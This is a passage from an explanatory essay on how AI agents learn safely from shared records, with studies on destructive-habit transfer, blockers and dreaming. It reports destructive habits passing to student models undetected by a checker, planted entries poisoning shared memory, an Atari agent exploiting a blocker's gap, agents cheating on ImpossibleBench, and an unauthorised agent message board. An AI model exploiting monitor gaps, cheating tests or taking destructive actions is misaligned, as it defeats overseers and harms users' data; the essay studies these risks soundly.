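2. The teacher wrote 400 plans for 60 safe tasks that didn't call for deleting anything, such as writing a report.
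3. A filter threw out every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool.
4. A student, another copy of the same model, trained only on what was left.

The student then faced ambiguous problems in a simulation, such as a suspicious file that it could either delete or archive. It could investigate before acting, and its actions changed the simulated environment. The researchers also trained a control student whose teacher had seen the same tasks with reversible actions, such as archiving, instead of destructive ones.

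| Agent | First important action was destructive | Attempts that ended in destruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

A language model added to check the plans removed only one of 1,200. The students remained just as destructive in a simpler test where they only had to choose an action.

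Dang and colleagues don't know what carried the habit. Style seems an unlikely explanation, because the destructive teacher and the control teacher wrote plans in a similar style, yet only the destructive teacher's students became destructive. The filtering may instead have passed on information. It removed 39–84% of the destructive teacher's plans and almost none of the control's, so the missing tasks may have formed a pattern that no check of individual plans could find. But the habit also passed between larger models, where the filter removed much less.

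The results varied a lot. In the simpler test, three students that differed only in the random details of their training chose a destructive action in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of cases. The students nearly always obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy something. All the models were trained with LoRA, so Nief's objection remains unanswered.

These risks come from training, and none of the experiments tested an agent that only reads another agent's records while it works. For that kind of sharing, the better-supported risk is that the agent will copy a visible mistake.

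### Planted records and unofficial sharing

Someone with access to a shared store could also add false records on purpose. In the cascade example, two planted entries for the wrong remedy would mislead every later agent in all groups, rather than in 15.5% of them, if the agents took the entries for independent choices. Recording the source of each entry helps, because an agent can then count two entries from the same source as one.

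The harm a false rule does depends on the task. Wang and colleagues gave an agent deliberately wrong rules for 30 tasks in simulated apps, and it succeeded on 20% of them, compared with 23% without any rules and 40% with good ones. The agent therefore failed only about one more task with wrong rules than with none. A wrong rule could do far more harm if it led an agent to delete a backup.

A company can check what goes into its own store, but agents may share information through channels those checks don't cover, like the unauthorised message board in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. Such channels also make the agents' results harder to interpret, since ten agents that reach the same conclusion after reading the same board provide much less evidence than ten that reach it separately.

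## Does learning from records make agents quicker and safer?

Despite these risks, one clear advantage of other people's records over trial and error is that someone else has already made the mistakes. Most errors on a server cause a few minutes of downtime, but nobody can undo the deletion of the only backup. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, point out that an agent that learns purely from rewards won't avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action or a similar one. If an error is unacceptable even once, the agent has to learn about it in some other way.

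Agents can also avoid some dangers by predicting them, without records or trial and error. Saunders and colleagues note that chemists avoid certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them, because they can work out what would happen. But this requires a good understanding of the system, and Azure's engineers argued that usually nobody understands a large data centre that well.

### What 300 safe repairs prove

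Suppose the company's agent repairs 300 faults without losing any data. If its accident rate is $p$ per repair, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that the company can't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx1\%.$$

The agent could therefore still lose data as often as once in every hundred repairs. After $n$ safe repairs, the upper limit on the rate of data loss is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe repairs.

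If one repair in 10,000 causes an accident, an agent has only a 3% chance of seeing one in 300 repairs, so practice will teach it almost nothing about such accidents. But if 100 companies with similar servers pool 300 repairs each, the pool has a 95% chance of containing at least one accident, and every agent can learn from it. An agent that learns only from experience therefore needs pooled records to learn about rare disasters. Pooling works only if companies report their accidents.

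### Reading about a danger

An agent that has only read about a danger may fail to recognise it in practice. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 records of agents doing something risky, such as deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether they mattered. A language model simulated the tools, so no real files were at risk. The team then gave nine models three tests based on the same cases:

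| What the model had to do | Average pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Say whether a short description of the action was risky | Over 98% |
| Say whether the full record was risky | 78.2% |
| Continue the task safely from just before the risky action | 13.3% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Every case was risky, so a model could pass the first two tests by always answering yes, and the cases came from situations where agents had already gone wrong. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025. But among those tested, the stronger models were no better at acting safely once they had recognised a risk.

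The same knowledge was more useful in a separate check. Before each action, a second copy of the model read a short description of the planned action and objected if it seemed risky. With this check, the average pass rate across eight models on the third test rose from 14.0% to 69.3%, compared with 45.3% when the agent only received safety instructions. These rates measure only safety, so they don't show how many harmless actions the check rejected.

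A check on an agent's actions could stop many harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 would lose data, and the check stops 99% of those actions but also 1% of the harmless ones, it will stop about 101 harmless actions for every dangerous one. The agent also won't find out that the actions it was stopped from taking were harmless. The hot stove effect similarly keeps a learner from correcting its mistaken caution, but there the caution comes from the learner's own bad experience, which this agent hasn't had.

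### Blocking dangerous actions

Few experiments measure how much harm an agent does while it learns. In an early one, Saunders and colleagues chose a "catastrophe" in each of three Atari games. In *Pong* it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, in *Space Invaders*, shooting one's own barriers, and in *Road Runner* dying on the first level. Training then went as follows:

1. A person watches the agent play a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, the person substitutes a safe action and the agent receives a penalty.
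2. A neural network, the "blocker", learns to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The blocker replaces the person permanently, and the game runs at full speed.

The records in this method are judgements about what would have happened, so nobody has to cause a catastrophe to produce them.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the blocker oversaw them, agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, and deaths in *Road Runner* fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The protected agents also seemed to improve faster than agents that received the penalties but could still cause catastrophes.

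The penalised agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, the main cause was forgetting. Once an agent avoided the danger zone, it no longer received the penalties that had taught it to stay away. An agent that always took the action it rated highest still attempted 0.079 catastrophes per game while it was learning, but none after the team switched learning off.

The *Pong* blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had earned rewards for entering the danger zone. But in *Road Runner*, an agent could score more points by dying and repeating part of the first level. After 16 million frames, one agent found a corner of the screen where an early version of the blocker failed to recognise the danger. An agent that earns more reward from a dangerous action will in effect search for gaps in the records the blocker learned from.

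A person could prevent every catastrophe in this experiment at the last moment, which isn't true of many real ones. If an agent switches off the nightly backup, for example, the loss may come weeks later, and no single action just before it would look dangerous.

### Learning from logged costs

A log can also record harm separately from success. Let $c$ be a cost, such as 1 for each loss of data. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common form of the problem:

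$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le\kappa\quad\text{and}\quad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. The last condition, like pessimism, keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior.

Suppose restarting a server fixes 82% of faults and loses data 0.1% of the time, while re-imaging it fixes 99% and loses data 3% of the time. If only the average rate of data loss is limited, to 1%, the best policy still re-images the server for 31% of faults and fixes about 87% overall. For errors that must never happen, stricter methods require every situation the agent enters to be safe.

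*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compares several methods on tasks in which a simple simulated robot presses buttons, moves in circles or reaches a goal. These are averages over five of the tasks:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three earlier methods | 0.50–0.51 | 2.1–3.7 |
| Copying only the safe trajectories | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| The paper's own method | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The earlier methods earned more reward but did much more harm. Behavioural cloning trained only on safe trajectories had the lowest average cost, so careful selection can achieve much of what a more complicated method does. The new method earned slightly more reward than behavioural cloning but had a slightly higher cost. Its cost also varied a lot, averaging 0.79 ± 2.10 on one button task.

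These methods need a log that includes safety penalties, which often haven't been recorded. *OSIL* (2026) instead infers which behaviour is unsafe from trajectories that someone has marked as undesirable. The log may contain no examples of the worst errors, such as deleting the only backup, because competent engineers don't make them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case by combining a log of safe behaviour with a description of what the agent must not do.

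### Records first, then limited practice

An agent can learn from records first and then practise with safeguards. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failure-Aware RL* with a real robot arm on three tasks: pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, pushing past a moving obstacle, and a football task with boundaries. They counted the failures that needed a person to step in, such as a broken object.

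Before the robot practised, the system learned three things from recorded demonstrations. Successful attempts taught it how to do the task, and demonstrations of escapes from near-failures taught it a recovery policy. It also learned to predict failures, using both successful and failed attempts. During practice, it estimated the risk of each proposed action over the next $H$ steps:

$$C=\sum_{i=0}^{H}\gamma^i\,P(\text{failure at step }i).$$

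If $C$ was above a set limit, the recovery policy acted instead. For example, with $\gamma=1$ and a limit of 10%, predicted risks of 2%, 3% and 8% over three steps would add up to 13% and trigger the recovery policy.

On average, the number of failures needing human intervention fell by 73.1% and performance rose by 11.3%. This is good evidence that records can make practice safer without making it less effective. But about a quarter of the failures remained, which would be far too many if each one destroyed a company's data. The system also needed recorded failures to learn from, so some failures must happen before it can help prevent others.

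The recovery policy and the risk predictor stayed fixed during practice because there were too few failures to train them further, so they couldn't learn about new kinds of danger. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) describes a system that keeps updating its risk predictor as it practises, but it learns from its own attempts, some of which end in a safety violation.

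Practice might also undo the caution that an agent learned beforehand, as the forgetting in *Pong* suggests. But in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents that were trained to be safe and then to be helpful kept 84% of their improvement in safety. The study used another language model to simulate the results of the agents' actions, so it doesn't show what would happen on live systems.

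### The cost of making and checking records

Claims that records save time often leave out the time it takes to produce them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a blocker as

$$\text{time per judgement}\times\frac{\text{all observations}}{\text{dangerous observations}}\times\text{dangerous examples needed}.$$

In *Pong*, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, and about one observation in 166 was dangerous, so collecting 120 dangerous examples took $0.8\text{ seconds}\times166\times120$, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was dangerous, and collecting the same number of examples would take about 110 days. The safer an agent is to begin with, the longer a person has to watch it before seeing enough danger to teach a blocker. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore,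 the researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take at least a year.

A lesson for a language-model agent takes much less work to write, but people may still have to check it. If an engineer spends 30 minutes checking a lesson that saves 5 minutes per use, the agent has to use it six times to make up for the time spent checking. The agent also has to find the lesson when it is needed. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a system that had the right rule for a recurring puzzle in memory on 154 occasions but retrieved it on only 40. At that rate, about 23 faults that the lesson applies to would have to occur before it saved the 30 minutes spent checking it.

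Records can still speed up an agent's own work, as ReasoningBank's did, but its low cost in tokens doesn't include any human checking.

### A design for the server company

To combine these methods, the company could first select and check its records, then train agents on them or let agents retrieve them. The agents would practise in simulation before acting under limits. The company would then record the results and review lessons before sharing them. No experiment has tested the whole sequence, but there is evidence for parts of it.

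The evidence is strongest for selecting and checking the records. Xiong's agents did much better when a strict check decided which records they stored. In *Road Runner*, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training examples, which cut the death rate to a twentieth. Both teams could tell what the right answer was, though. It is less clear how well checking works when the reviewers are unsure, or how much checking a company should pay for.

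The company then has to choose between training and retrieval. If it stores warnings, it also has to show them at the right time, as Sentry does. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* describes another way, in which a second agent tracks what has happened during a task and decides when to remind the first. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the first agent, the share of command-line tasks solved rose from 38% to 46%. But performance fell when the second agent was a smaller model without special training. Nobody seems to have compared training and retrieval on the same accident records to see which prevents more harm.

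Simulation lets an agent make dangerous mistakes safely. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reconstructs driving scenes in which a human expert took over before an accident, so that the driving model can practise them by trial and error. The company could similarly use spare machines to recreate faults where an engineer overruled the agent, and let the agent practise on them. However, a simulation contains only the dangers its builders know about or have recorded, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that people's reactions can be simulated accurately for many tasks.

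On live servers, the agent should start with few permissions. It might restart machines by itself but need approval to re-image one, and be unable to delete backups. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends such limits and strict monitoring, and warns that an agent that starts from records must still meet safety requirements once it begins to act. Letting the agent practice is probably worth the risk, since even a modest amount of practice helped Ostrovski's passive agents. The agent should also be free to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that instructions to quit risky tasks made language-model agents substantially safer and had little effect on how well they completed tasks. But the robot, *Atari* and language-model experiments don't show how well such limits work over years of use or against unforeseen dangers.

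Limits also complicate the agent's own records. If a safety check replaces a re-image with a restart and the log shows only the re-image, a later learner will credit the wrong action. The company should therefore record the proposed action, the action taken and the reason for any change. Lorica suggests testing whether the records help by comparing the agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks. The company should compare accidents as well as completed repairs, though it would need a very large number of repairs to detect a change in rare accidents.

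Finally, someone should review a lesson before it applies to every agent. A column in Diário de Notícias describes a hypothetical agent that mistakes a customer's one-time exception for a general rule and saves it to a shared store. The next day, other agents apply it to all customers. The column suggests asking who approved a change, on what evidence, and how to restore the earlier version.

Agents can learn dangerous lessons from harmless exchanges. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to act without checking on high-stakes tasks. With memory, stronger Claude models also cheated more on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. These experiments mostly used one family of models, and the researchers designed some of the scenarios to bring out harm. Still, the results support having reviewers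 store each lesson with the conditions under which it applies. It isn't yet known how many bad lessons human reviewers would catch, or how much good advice they would reject.

### Anthropic's "dreams"

In May 2026, Anthropic launched a service that reviews agents' work between sessions, which it calls dreaming. According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Dreams*, the service addresses a common problem: agents add notes to a store as they work, and over many sessions these notes become repetitive, contradictory or out of date. A dream works like this:

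1. A developer selects an existing store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions. The developer can add instructions, such as to focus on coding preferences and ignore one-off debugging notes.
2. A Claude model reads the store and the transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights.
3. It writes the result to a separate store, leaving the original unchanged.
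4. The developer inspects the new store and either gives it to future agents or discards it.

The developer can also watch what the model reads and writes while the dream runs, and can read the transcript afterwards, which gives some record of where the new entries came from. But human review is optional, since dreaming can also update the store automatically, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Replacing old entries with the latest value is also risky if that value is wrong, for example because an agent has just recorded a false success.

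Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports on research into dreaming. In one experiment, described in Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), Claude played *Pokémon Red* and noted that a building was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west. Misled by the note, Claude fell off the same ledge three times and failed to reach the next city. The dreaming process then compared the note with the session's full log and corrected it, and Claude reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single example, but it supports keeping the original records, since the model could not have found the mistake from the notes alone.

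Dreaming can also organise a large collection of documents. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports a test in which Claude turned about 350,000 company documents into a wiki and then answered 25 questions. As the number of dreaming sessions rose from 2 to 128, its answers went from meeting 13% of the grading criteria to meeting 48%. A Korean summary of the research, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), adds that answers met 53% of the criteria with search alone and 61% with search and the wiki together. On another task, where finding a single document was usually enough, the wiki gave no clear benefit.

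Anthropic charges for the tokens each dream uses, so the cost grows roughly in line with the number and length of the transcripts. A dream takes between minutes and a few hours. One customer, the legal technology company Harvey, reported that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its own tests. Its agents must have completed fewer than 17% of the tasks before, so other customers may have much less to gain.

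The documented process doesn't test whether agents work better or more safely with the new store than with the old one. The original store still exists, so the server company could run that test before choosing one, by giving agents a set of past faults on spare machines, half with each store.
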